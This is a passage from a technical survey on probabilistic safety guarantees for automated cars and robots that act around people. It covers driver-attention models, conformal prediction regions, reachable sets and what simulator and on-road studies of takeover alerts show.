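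If designers average the drivers' recovery probabilities before calculating the risk, they get 33 instead of 44. This happens because drivers who recover slowly contribute little to the average recovery probability but spend much more time inattentive.

A small experiment can miss slow drivers altogether. A random sample of 17 drivers, the number in the DeepTake data, has a 42 per cent chance of including none. Even if all 17 met the limit, designers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that at most 16 per cent of all drivers exceed it. To lower that bound to 5 per cent, they would need 59 randomly chosen drivers, all within the limit. These figures hold only if designers know each driver's true risk. In practice they would have to estimate it, which requires more data from each driver.

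Suilen and colleagues describe methods that extend this reasoning to models with many parameters. Designers treat each parameter value as a draw from an unknown distribution, analyse a sample of draws, and get a guarantee for a new draw. Suilen and colleagues give the example of a drone flying in uncertain weather. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) proves similar guarantees for physical disturbances. With a chosen confidence, the system stays safe for a given number of steps with at least a chosen probability. Both approaches rely on independent samples, so applying them to differences between drivers requires sampling different people.

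People can also follow different strategies. *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a pilot study in which people reached for targets while a robot either helped or disturbed them, with probabilities from 10 to 90 per cent. One group adjusted its effort to the likelihood of a disturbance, while another compensated strongly however unlikely a disturbance was. A model with one adjustable rate could not represent both groups, because the second group hardly responded to that likelihood.

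Designers can synthesise one controller for everybody or let the controller depend on the person. Suilen and colleagues make the same distinction for the drone, which may or may not be able to observe the weather before it selects a strategy. A car usually has to infer the type of driver from behaviour. In the example, a new driver is slow with probability 5 per cent. If the driver then ignores all alerts for a minute, or 15 checks, Bayes' rule raises this to

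0.05 × 0.98¹⁵ / (0.05 × 0.98¹⁵ + 0.95 × 0.809¹⁵) ≈ 48 per cent.

*Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) uses a similar update for a robot near people. The robot keeps a probability that the person is "concerned" about danger and revises it after each movement it observes. Its prediction combines the person's best action with a random one to allow for erratic behaviour. The method depends on "concerned" and "unconcerned" being a good description of people, and the robot has to act before it has seen enough to tell which type the person is.

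### The person as an opponent

A more cautious approach is to treat the person as an opponent in a game. The controller chooses an action a, the person chooses a response h, and chance determines the next state. The controller's best guarantee then satisfies

V(s) = min_a max_h [ c(s, a, h) + Σ P(s′ | s, a, h) V(s′) ].

This has the same form as worst-case value iteration. Suilen and colleagues describe interval models as games against an opponent called nature, which chooses the probabilities. In a game against a person, the opponent can also choose actions, such as stepping in front of a robot.

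The result depends on what the opponent can observe. If the robot in the corridor chooses each side with equal probability, and the opponent chooses p without seeing the robot's choice, the chance of a blocked pass is ½p + ½(1 − p) = 0.5. An opponent who sees the robot's choice can block it with probability 0.7. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, the controller's guaranteed reward falls from 75 to 55 when the opponent can see its last action. Designers have to decide which assumption is realistic for pedestrians and drivers.

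They also have to limit the opponent's moves. If the two-state driver can refuse to recover after the first lapse, the expected risk rises to about 1,310, and no combination of alerts meets the limit of 100. If the controller can also stop the car, it will do so at the first lapse, because an alert that never works only prolongs the danger. In the earlier motorway example, stopping at once was better only if fewer than about 5 per cent of drivers responded, so at higher response rates this cautious controller would be more dangerous.

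Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that researchers use such games in computer security to analyse attackers and defenders of a network. An attacker looks for the defender's weakest point, whereas most drivers want to avoid a crash. The game can still give a valid bound for people who don't want to cause harm, but the bound may be far from their actual behaviour.

*Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (2025) lets designers adjust the range of human actions that a robot must guard against. With a narrow range, the robot relies more on its prediction of the person and is less cautious. The guarantee covers only actions within the range, so its strength depends on how well the designers can justify the range they chose.

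*Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2016) gives the opponent only the choices that the human model leaves open. In its example, a person follows a pavement, avoids obstacles and collects litter. A table of learned action values determines how likely each step is, but it accounts for only the nearest obstacle. If two obstacles are equally near, the model does not specify which one the person will avoid. Junges and colleagues leave this choice to the opponent and keep the learned probabilities for everything else. They suggest doing the same for table entries based on too little data, but have not implemented this.

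The robot then needs a strategy that works however the open choices turn out. On an 8 by 8 grid, the game had 16 million states, and the program took over 20 hours to build it and three hours to calculate the probabilities. When they modelled only the person, the researchers could analyse a 20 by 20 grid, with about a million states. At that size, engineers could run the analysis during design but not while a robot is moving.

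### When a driver's responses change

All these methods describe a person's behaviour when the data was collected. Adding new data to the old does not correct for later changes in that behaviour. Suppose a driver recovers with probability 0.191 during the first 500 inattentive checks, then gets used to the alerts and recovers with probability 0.05 during the next 100. The overall rate is about 0.168, and Hoeffding's interval runs from 0.112 to 0.223, which excludes the driver's current probability of 0.05. The highest risk calculated from this interval is 53, while the driver's actual risk is 116.

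*Learning-Based Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control for Adaptive Cruise Control* (2020) calculates a separate set of possible transition probabilities for each driving mode, such as a particular way of accelerating. A mode with few observations gets a large set, which makes the controller more cautious in that mode. The set shrinks as data arrive, which is sensible only while the driver's true probabilities stay the same.

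If the designers used only the latest 100 checks, the interval would run from 0 to 0.186, and they would at least know that they could no longer guarantee the limit. But at the lower recovery rate, collecting 100 inattentive checks takes three or four drives, and for a driver who has not changed, the short record makes the interval needlessly wide.

A monitor can instead check directly for signs of change. Suppose it raises an alarm whenever a lapse lasts longer than a minute despite all alerts. This happens in 4 per cent of lapses, or once in about 16 drives, when the recovery probability is 0.191, and in 46 per cent of lapses when it is 0.05. If the alarm requires two such lapses out of three, the probability of a false alarm in any three lapses is 0.5 per cent, but the monitor detects a drop to 0.05 within three lapses only 44 per cent of the time.

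The delay is hard to avoid. *Robust Bayesian inference in complex models with possibility theory* (2022) explains that only later observations can distinguish a lasting change from a single outlier, though it covers detecting changes in general rather than in people. Designers also need to assume how often changes occur, because without such an assumption the paper's method would find a change at every observation.

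The fallback has to respond to each lapse as it happens, because waiting for a second long one would leave the driver unprotected during the first. The monitor decides only whether the model needs revision. If the car begins to stop after 15 seconds of inattention, the record can't show how long the worst lapses would have lasted without the fallback. The monitor has to count these lapses as unresolved, because leaving them out would make the driver appear to recover faster.

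### When no value in the range is right

If the model has the wrong structure, even a wide range of probabilities may not contain the truth. The previous section described a population with many brief distractions and a few long spells of drowsiness. The two-state model with r between 0.13 and 0.25 fails for these drivers in both directions:

| Time since the alerts began | Still inattentive, in the two-state model | Still inattentive, in the mixed population |
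|---|---|---|
| 16 s | 32 to 57% | 20% |
| 2 min | At most 1.5% | 4% |

The result is the same if r can vary within its range from one check to the next. Designers can detect the problem by comparing the distributions of predicted and recorded lapse durations, not just the averages. They can then add a state for drowsiness or make recovery depend on how long the lapse has lasted.

This comparison becomes impossible for very rare events. *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (2021) tested common models of human driving against trajectories that drones recorded above German motorways. The models failed to capture how people drove at the probabilities the study treats as relevant to safety, 10⁻⁸ or less. To show directly and with 95 per cent confidence that an event is this rare, researchers would need about 300 million independent cases without it. A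 stated probability of 10⁻⁸ therefore depends largely on the assumed shape of the distribution, which the models got wrong.

### How cautious a controller should be

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give the worst case. Wu and colleagues write that worst-case methods are often too conservative and limit performance, and Suilen and colleagues make a similar point about methods that ignore how likely different probabilities are. An over-cautious alert system can also be dangerous, because drivers may learn to ignore it or switch it off. But a controller designed for the average driver can meet its risk limit while one driver in 20 has nearly three times the permitted risk.

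Designers can resolve part of the disagreement by working out why the range is wide. If they have too little data, more observations will narrow it, so the extra caution is temporary. If people differ, the range will stay wide however much data they collect, and a single controller that covers all of it will give every driver alerts that only a few need.

For some drivers, no alert reduces the risk enough. The slow driver in the example has a risk of 273 even with all alerts on throughout every lapse, so robust synthesis for the whole population would find no solution. Using the population average instead would hide this problem without solving it. It would be better to use a controller that suits most drivers, identify those who do not respond, and give them a different fallback or not let them use the automated mode.

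The requirement should then apply to individual drivers, for example that at least 99 per cent of them have an expected risk below 100. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes 299 randomly chosen drivers, all of whom meet the limit. Somebody still has to decide whether one driver in a hundred may exceed the limit, and how high that driver's risk may be.

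## Controllers that act on predicted human movement

The driver model has three levels of attention and eight combinations of alerts, but a robot or car moving among people has to deal with positions and speeds, which vary continuously. Its controller predicts a region that each person will probably stay in for the next few seconds, and keeps the robot or car out of it. A larger region is safer but leaves less room to move.

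Designers can derive this region from a limit on how fast people move, from a model of where the person is going, or from the past errors of a trained predictor.

### Everywhere a person could be

A reachable set contains every position a person could reach in a given time. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) uses such sets in SARA shield, a safety controller for robot arms.

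In every control cycle, SARA shield takes the next step of the arm's intended movement and adds a braking manoeuvre that brings the arm to a stop. It then calculates everywhere each part of the person's body could be until the arm has stopped, assuming only a maximum speed, such as 1.6 m/s. If these regions do not overlap the space the arm will pass through, the arm takes the step. Otherwise, it carries out the braking manoeuvre from the last plan that passed the check, so an arm that starts at rest always has a verified way to stop.

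Suppose the robot arm needs 0.25 seconds to stop, and the measurement of the person's hand position is 0.05 seconds old and may be off by 2 cm. If the hand moves no faster than 1.6 metres per second, it could be up to 1.6 × 0.3 + 0.02 = 0.5 metres from its measured position when the robot stops. This limit holds whatever the person intends, but a fast arm movement can exceed the assumed speed.

The 2024 version of SARA shield also allows contact when the arm's kinetic energy is too low to cause pain or injury. The safe contact force is up to 20 times higher for a person who can move away than for one the robot clamps, so the shield calculates which kind of contact is possible.

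The region grows with the time the machine needs to stop. For a car that needs three seconds, it extends 4.8 metres around every pedestrian, including those waiting at the kerb. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) gives the example of two automated cars stuck at a zebra crossing because the region around one pedestrian is too large. *SanDRA* (2025), a system for automated cars, restricts the region to behaviour that follows assumed traffic rules. This gives the car more room, but the guarantee does not cover people who break those rules.

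Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, measured how much space this caution takes up by comparing reachable sets for a maximum speed of 2 m/s with regions based on a trained forecast. The forecast regions had a 7.6 times smaller volume, which would mean about half the radius if both were spheres. The extra space allows the reachable-set method, in its strictest form, to rule out any contact with a moving arm as long as its assumptions hold.

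### A wider region when the model fails

A person walking towards a door will probably keep going, so a robot that relies on this can leave less space around them. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) predicts walking with the exponential formula introduced earlier, in which β describes how consistently a person picks the best action. The paper treats β as the robot's confidence in its model. If a person walks around a coffee spill that the robot doesn't know about, the model fits badly, so the robot lowers its estimate of β and spreads its prediction over more directions.

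For example, suppose a person can step ahead, left or right, and the model assigns a value of 1 to stepping ahead and 0 to the other two. With β = 3, the probability of stepping ahead is 0.91 and that of each side is 0.045. With β = 0, all three have probability 1/3. The robot initially considers both values of β equally likely and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule:

| Steps observed so far | Probability that β = 0 | Predicted probability that the next step is to the left |
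|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 19% |
| Three ahead | 5% | 6% |
| Three ahead, one left | 27% | 12% |
| Three ahead, two left | 73% | 25% |
| Three ahead, three left | 95% | 32% |

The three earlier steps forward slow the response to the first step to the left, so Fisac and colleagues gradually reduce the weight of older observations. They also use about ten values of β instead of two.

The planner rejects any point on a route where the probability of a collision exceeds 1 per cent, after adding a margin for the robot's deviations from its planned path. Like a shield's threshold for single actions, this limit applies to each moment separately, so the risk over a whole route can be higher. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that treating each moment separately is optimistic, but argue that the robot can change its route when the predicted risk rises. Their claim that collisions can be made arbitrarily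 unlikely therefore depends partly on how well the replanning works.

Even with β = 0, the prediction is not a worst case. A person who takes 16 half-metre steps in random directions typically ends up about two metres from where they started, but they would be eight metres away if they walked straight towards a destination missing from the model. Frequent updates help because the robot then relies less on long-range predictions.

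Fisac and colleagues tested the method by recording 48 walks by 16 people and replaying them around a simulated quadcopter. They compared the adaptive method with two fixed values of β, one low and one high. When the model was complete, all three performed similarly. When the coffee spill was missing from the model, the adaptive method generally kept the quadcopter further from the person and got it to the goal sooner. When the person's destination was missing, the distances were similar, but the adaptive method was several seconds faster. The study measured distances and travel times, not collision rates, and the recorded people couldn't react to the quadcopter.

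*A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (2018) extended the approach to several robots and people. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) made the approach faster by simulating 8,192 possible movements of a person in parallel on a graphics processor. It produced about 125 predictions per second for one person.

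They tested it with a real robot and up to five people in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres. At first, the robot was too cautious because the predictions filled most of the free space. The researchers then ruled out sudden fast movement by people who were standing still, and the robot moved among five people at an average of 0.7 m/s. Reachable sets would have left it even less free space. In the three seconds the predictions covered, one person walking at 1.42 m/s can reach any point in a circle of 57 square metres, which is larger than the room.

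Lu and colleagues also observed near misses but do not say how many. They attribute them to tracking errors and to differences between the model and people's actual behaviour.

### Regions from the errors of a forecast

Conformal prediction can turn any trajectory forecast into a region with a stated probability of containing the person. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, use such regions as constraints for a planner. They train a network to predict people's paths and then apply it to recorded trajectories that it did not see in training. The score for each future time step τ is the distance between the person's actual position Y and the predicted position Ŷ:

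R_τ = ‖Y_τ − Ŷ_τ‖.

A region that is right 90 per cent of the time at each step can be wrong much more often over a whole route. If δ is the permitted probability of an error on the whole route and T the number of steps, the method therefore permits only δ/T at each step. With n calibration trajectories, the radius C_τ is the score in position

(n + 1)(1 − δ/T), rounded up,

when the scores for that step are in ascending order. The probabilities of an error at the individual steps then add up to at most δ, so

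P(‖Y_τ − Ŷ_τ‖ ≤ C_τ for every τ from 1 to T) ≥ 1 − δ.

Suppose the designers have 99 calibration trajectories and want 90 per cent over five steps of half a second. They permit an error of 0.1/5 = 0.02 at each step, and 100 × 0.98 = 98, so each radius is the 98th smallest of the 99 scores. The robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from the person. With invented scores, the planner's constraints are:

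| Time ahead | 98th smallest score | Minimum distance from the predicted position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.20 m | 0.70 m |
| 1.0 s | 0.35 m | 0.85 m |
| 1.5 s | 0.50 m | 1.00 m |
| 2.0 s | 0.70 m | 1.20 m |
| 2.5 s | 0.90 m | 1.40 m |

If the person is at most 0.9 metres from the predicted position and the robot is at least 1.4 metres from it, they are at least 0.5 metres apart. So if the planner finds a route and the new person's trajectory comes from the same distribution as the other 99, the robot stays at least 0.5 metres from the person at all five moments with probability at least 0.9. As with other conformal guarantees, this probability is an average over possible calibration sets. The guarantee does not cover the time between the five moments.

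For ten steps, the method needs the 99th score, which is the largest. For 11 steps, it would need a 100th score, which does not exist, so the region becomes infinite. In general, designers need at least T/δ − 1 trajectories, which is 1,199 for 60 steps and a 95 per cent guarantee.

In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) give each trajectory a single score, its largest error at any step, so they don't have to divide δ. In the example, the radius would be the 90th smallest of these scores, however many steps there are. The drawback is that the region is as large after half a second as at the end.

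The robot can also make a new plan at every step. The guarantee then requires correct forecasts only for the next step, so the robot in the example would need to keep 0.7 metres from the next predicted position each time. It still has to plan further ahead to avoid getting stuck, and the guarantee assumes it finds a route every time. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) addresses this assumption with regions that the planner updates during operation.

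### Violations, efficiency and certification

Lindemann and colleagues tested their planner on 500 simulated encounters between a robot and three pedestrians. The regions for the whole route were meant to contain the pedestrians in at least 95 per cent of encounters, and did so in 498 of the 500, which shows how cautious the correction for several steps is. The tests penalised high speeds and so, indirectly, long routes. The average penalty was 414 for a planner that committed to its whole route at the start, 13 per cent higher than the 367 for one that replanned at every step.

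In a second experiment, a car crossed a simulated intersection with four pedestrians. It came closer to a pedestrian than allowed in one of 100 runs, against a permitted rate of 5 per cent. The result is encouraging but does not quite test the theorem. The runs lasted 60 steps, but the researchers had too few trajectories and divided δ by only 30, so the guarantee over a whole run is only 90 per cent. They also used the smallest radius calculated for each prediction distance, and let the planner violate its constraints slightly when it could not find a route.

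A permitted failure rate of 5 per cent per run is also far too high for industrial certification. Each run lasted 30 seconds, so a car running continuously could come too close six times an hour. Collaborative robots commonly have to meet performance level d of the standard ISO 13849-1, which requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

Thumm and colleagues (2026) aim for this level by replacing the reachable sets in SARA shield with conformal regions. They divide each forecast error by the uncertainty the network predicts, so the region grows when, for example, the person is partly hidden. A monitor detects inputs unlike the training data and replaces them with positions from an earlier forecast, which reduced interruptions by 24 per cent in real operation.

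They calculate a rate of at most 0.95 dangerous failures per million hours, with 99.999 per cent confidence. The calculation assumes that people move as in the test data and spend only 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's workspace. If the risk is proportional to that time, the limit for somebody who works there continuously would be about 25 per million hours, well outside the range required for performance level d. The researchers call their result necessary but not sufficient for that level.

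### When the person reacts to the robot

The conformal guarantee requires new trajectories to come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Lindemann and colleagues therefore assume that the robot's actions do not change how people move. They consider this approximately true for a car that drives conservatively. Fisac and colleagues make a similar assumption, but Lu and colleagues found that people often adjusted their movements to the robot.

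A smaller prediction region lets the car drive closer to pedestrians, who may then swerve and leave the region. Measuring their new behaviour gives a larger region, which makes the car stay farther away, and the pedestrians change their behaviour again. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift because the controller causes the change.

As an invented example, suppose that when a car uses a radius of r metres, 90 per cent of pedestrians stay within 1.1 − 0.3r metres of their predicted path. The designers start cautiously with a radius of 2 metres and find that 0.5 metres would have been enough. But that measurement holds only for the old controller. If they reduce the radius to 0.5 metres, the car drives closer and the radius it needs rises to 0.95 metres.

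### Guarantees on average over time

Adaptive conformal methods adjust the predicted region during operation. In a simple version, the controller adds 9 cm to the region's radius whenever the person leaves the region and subtracts 1 cm whenever the person stays inside. If the radius settles, the person must be staying inside nine times for each time they leave, so the miss rate approaches 10 per cent. As long as the radius stays between 0 and 2 metres, the miss rate over 1,000 predictions is within two percentage points of 10 per cent, even if people's behaviour changes.

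As with coverage averaged over classes, the average miss rate can be low even if the predictions fail in the dangerous cases. If one prediction in ten concerns a person close to the car, the region could be wrong for all of those predictions and right for the rest, and the miss rate would still be 10 per cent.

*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses adaptive prediction regions to build shields during operation. These shields can respond to unforeseen changes, but the conformal guarantee does not cover any particular encounter.

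### Limiting the effect of each update

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead change the controller in stages and add an allowance for people's reaction to each change. They run the current controller, record people's movements and calculate the radius q that would have been sufficient. Let κ be an upper limit on how much the required radius can change for each metre of change in the radius in use. The new radius r′ must then satisfy

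r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|,

where r is the old radius. If q is smaller than r, the smallest solution is

r′ = (q + κr) / (1 + κ).

If q is larger, the solution is (q − κr) / (1 − κ), which requires κ to be less than 1.

In the example, suppose the designers know only that κ is at most 0.5. The table compares this rule with simply using the latest measurement, ignoring sampling error:

| Stage | Radius from the latest measurement | Radius then needed | Radius with the allowance | Radius then needed |
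|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 m | 0.50 m | 2.00 m | 0.50 m |
| After one update | 0.50 m | 0.95 m | 1.00 m | 0.80 m |
| After two updates | 0.95 m | 0.82 m | 0.87 m | 0.84 m |
| After three updates | 0.82 m | 0.86 m | 0.85 m | 0.85 m |

Without the allowance, the radius is too small after the first and third updates. Adding it keeps the radius large enough throughout, although the margin is only a few millimetres by the third update.

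The method also adds a statistical margin because the measurements come from a limited sample. With 1,000 recorded encounters and a target of 90 per cent, it uses the 939th smallest score instead of roughly the 900th. The theorem then guarantees, with 95 per cent confidence in the recorded data, that the next controller is safe in at least 90 per cent of encounters. This guarantee applies to each update separately. Over 20 updates, the 5 per cent chances of a bad sample add up to 100 per cent, so the theorem does not guarantee that all 20 controllers meet the target.

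The researchers tested the method in a simulation in which a pedestrian moved away from an approaching car, but the forecast did not account for this reaction. The radius fell from its cautious starting value to about 0.78, and the regions still met the 90 per cent target. When they recalibrated without the allowance, the share of pedestrians who stayed within the region dropped to nearly zero in the first few rounds, then recovered. With a fixed radius of about 0.54, the share stayed near zero, although the car reached its goal at a lower cost.

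These failures were not necessarily collisions, because a simulated pedestrian who left the region was moving away from the car. In a second experiment, with one controlled quadcopter and five others, no method caused a collision. The other five had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so they made up for weaknesses in the controller. The initial caution limited progress towards the goal. When the new method reduced the radius from 8 metres to about 1, the progress score rose from 1.6 to 2.68.

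The guarantee depends on κ, which is hard to determine for human behaviour. A pedestrian at the kerb may wait if a car approaches at 30 km/h and cross if it approaches at 28 km/h. A small change in the controller then moves the pedestrian by several metres, so no useful limit on this sensitivity exists. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating people's sensitivity from data, but these data come from controllers that designers have already tried. Their proof that the radius converges covers only values of κ below 1/3, but in the quadcopter experiment the radius also settled with κ at 0.6.

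Researchers have proposed other ways to deal with the circularity. Binny also alternates between calibration and controller updates, and gives conditions under which this converges. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a proof of convergence is not a guarantee for each controller along the way. It also describes a method that reweights old trajectories by how likely they would be under the new controller. For example, if the new controller makes swerving twice as likely, each recorded swerve counts double. Reweighting cannot account for reactions missing from the recordings.

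### Combining forecasts with reachable sets

Reachable sets avoid the circularity because they don't depend on why a person moves. The set contains a pedestrian's new position whether they swerve because of the car or for some other reason, as long as they stay below the assumed speed.

A controller can therefore use a forecast to choose an efficient route, and use a reachable set to make sure that it can still stop. *SanDRA* does this by planning the car's interaction with other road users around their most likely movements, and checking safety against all movements that the assumed traffic rules allow. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) similarly has a fallback controller take over from the forecast-based planner in unfamiliar situations.

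The fallback must end in a state that remains safe indefinitely. For a robot arm, this can be a complete stop. A car that stops on a motorway, however, is in danger. *SanDRA* gives the example of switching to an adaptive cruise controller that has been proved correct, which keeps the car moving at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.

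## What tests with people show

All the guarantees described so far depend on assumptions about people, such as how fast they walk or how often they respond to an alert. Tests with people can contradict these assumptions and reveal behaviour that the designers did not include in the model, such as drivers silencing a warning with a knee. However, a model can cover far more situations than any experiment, including events that happen once in a million drives, and can compare trillions of controllers.

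### The Safe-SCAD simulator study

The University of York's *Safe-SCAD demonstrator project final report* describes how the project behind the driver case tested its prototype in a driving simulator at the University of Virginia. The conclusions such an experiment can support depend on what the system is compared with. For example, each participant might drive once with the automatic alert system and once with a baseline in which an experimenter triggers the warnings by hand.

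When each participant uses both systems, a person who always reacts slowly does so under both, so differences between people largely cancel out. But people improve with practice, so half the participants should start with one system and half with the other.

In the baseline, the experimenter's judgement would replace the sensors, the network and the controller. The comparison would therefore test whether the automatic system warns people as well as an attentive human observer. It could not show how much the alerts help, because participants would receive alerts in both conditions.

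Such a comparison would not test the limit on risk either. The University of York's project page lists controllers "guaranteed to satisfy" key requirements among the main results, but that guarantee comes from the synthesis and applies to the model. To test the limit directly, researchers would have to record the driver's true state throughout full-length drives, add up the risk points and compare the average with 100.

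That would be feasible. In the two-state driver model, the risk of a 45-minute drive averages 31, with a standard deviation of about 35. With 30 independent drives, the average would be uncertain by about 13 points either way, precise enough to compare with 100. The drivers would have to lapse naturally, so the experiment would mostly be waiting.

### What a small sample can rule out

If nobody in an experiment fails to respond to an alert, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the true failure rate. With n independent trials, the limit is about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n.

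| Independent trials without a failure | Failure rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 15% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

What counts as a trial depends on the question. Lacuna Agency's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge*, a British simulator study of takeover requests, examined which activities a driver can safely do while the car drives itself. Suppose 100 people in such a study each complete eight takeovers, and all 800 succeed. If the trials were independent, the failure rate would be below 0.4 per cent. But eight takeovers by one person are little evidence about anyone else, so up to 3 per cent of people could still be unable to take over safely.

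Large effects are much easier to establish than small ones. UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* reports an experiment with 72 people in a simulated Level 3 car. The experiment varied the traffic and whether the car issued a warning. The probability of a collision during a takeover was 6 per cent with a timely warning and up to 52 per cent without one. This is good evidence that a warning helps in such a simulator, but the 6 per cent risk is still a reason to have a fallback that does not depend on the driver.

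It is harder to find out whether one alert is better than another. In an older simulator study by Safe-D, a transport research centre, drivers reacted to a failure of the automation much faster when any type of cue came first. Driving performance and workload did not differ significantly between simple and complex displays. The displays may still differ, because an experiment can miss a small difference. Suppose 24 drivers each try two displays, and the difference in reaction time varies between drivers with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. The experiment would then have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of 0.3 seconds, but would usually miss one of 0.1 seconds. The driver model distinguishes eight combinations of alerts, and some of these may differ by 0.1 seconds or less.

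More recent experiments adapt the alert to the driver, as the controller in the driver case does. In a University of Waterloo thesis, Umpaipant (2024) found that alerts tailored to drivers' cognitive state significantly improved response times and takeover performance in a large simulator. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) proposes a warning system personalised to the driver. Its two user studies varied the time drivers had to take over and whether the takeover request appeared on a head-up or head-down display, while participants typed text or searched for objects on a screen.

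### A month with attention reminders

Simulator tests expose people to alerts for about an hour. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 drivers who each used a Tesla Model 3 as their own car for a month. None of them had used partial automation before. The car's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which the driver must supervise.

Autopilot used the turning force on the steering wheel to infer whether the driver was holding it. If it detected no force, it showed a text message and a flashing blue light. After at most about 15 seconds it added a tone, and then two tones. In the last stage the tone was continuous and the car slowed down. Autopilot then became unavailable for the rest of the drive, which is called a lockout.

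The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. In 98 per cent of cases they responded before the first tone. Their behaviour changed over the month:

| Week | Reminders that stayed visual, per 1,000 miles | Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
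| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Visual reminders became 26 per cent more frequent and escalated ones 64 per cent less frequent. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the drivers had learned the sequence. The drivers did other things in the time before the reminder became unpleasant, then responded just enough to stop it.

The video recordings support this. Between the first and last weeks, the share of time drivers spent with both hands off the wheel around visual reminders rose by 33 percentage points. They also spent more time looking away from the road and doing things unrelated to driving. After a reminder ended, drivers who took their hands off the wheel again did so about a second sooner than in the first week.

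The 26 per cent probably understates the change. In the first week, drivers already had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80 per cent of the recorded reminders, so many of these were false alarms caused by a light grip. By the fourth week, this share had fallen to 43 per cent. If the same shares apply to the reminders without usable video, reminders to drivers with both hands off the wheel rose from about 50 to about 190 per 1,000 miles.

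The exact figures are uncertain. The statistical analysis uses a separate average rate for each driver but the same percentage change for all of them, so its margins of error may be too narrow for a group of 14. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the decline in lockouts comes mostly from that driver. The participants were also getting used to a new car, and there was no comparison group without reminders.

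The study did not measure whether the changes made driving safer or more dangerous. Crashes are too rare for a sample of this size to show a difference. By the rule of three, even 12,161 miles without a crash would be consistent with a rate of one crash per 4,000 miles.

### Responding without paying attention

Autopilot registers a response when the steering wheel moves or the driver uses certain controls. Drivers stopped 554 reminders with the scroll wheels on the steering wheel and 126 by moving the steering wheel with a knee or another part of the body. A car's own log would record all of these as successful alerts, so designers who estimated recovery probabilities from such logs would be measuring how well people operate the sensor.

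The visual reminder also took the drivers' eyes off the road. The share of time they spent looking at the road fell from 77 per cent before a reminder to 56 per cent while it was displayed, and the share spent looking at the display rose from 12 to 32 per cent. The DeepDECS driver model counts an alert as a nuisance, but a visual alert that has to be read can also add to the risk while it is on. Designers could account for this by giving each alert a risk score as well as a nuisance score.

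A system that tracks the driver's eyes, like the one in the driver case, would be harder to satisfy with a knee on the wheel. But drivers could still learn what it accepts, such as a quick glance at the road every few seconds.

### What adaptation does to fixed probabilities

The driver model has a fixed probability of a lapse and a fixed probability of recovery under each alert. In the Tesla study, however, drivers came to need reminders more often but let a smaller share of them escalate. Of all the reminders recorded, 4.6 per cent escalated in the first week and 0.8 per cent in the fourth. (The driver with 12 lockouts affects these percentages more than the rates in the table above, which describe a typical driver.) A model fitted to the first week would therefore overestimate how often drivers later let a reminder escalate and underestimate how often they need one.

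These two errors can cancel out in an average. Multiplying the estimated rates by the average durations gives about 970 seconds of active reminders per 1,000 miles in the first week and 1,040 in the fourth, an increase of 8 per cent. If a limit on expected risk adds the same points for every second, the total would hardly change, although by the fourth week the drivers had many short lapses and few long ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how quickly the danger grows with the length of a lapse. The calculation leaves out the time before each reminder, when the driver had let go of the wheel but Autopilot had not yet reacted.

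Drivers whose hands were off the wheel when a reminder began took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back, in both the first week and the last. After a month of false alarms, they had not visibly become less responsive, unlike the driver in the earlier example, who gradually stops responding because too many alerts are false. This may be because ignoring the reminder led to a lockout, which many drivers dislike far more than the reminder itself. An alert without such a consequence could lose its effect much sooner.

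A more general difficulty is that the drivers adapted to the controller's timing. Suppose designers notice that most people respond within three seconds, and extend the visual stage from 15 to 30 seconds to reduce the nuisance. This changes little in the model, but drivers on the road may learn that they now have 30 seconds for their phones. The response probabilities depend on both the driver and the controller, so a newly synthesised controller will change them, just as pedestrians change their paths when a car starts to drive closer to them. The remedy proposed for the pedestrian problem, changing the controller in small steps and measuring again after each one, also makes sense here.

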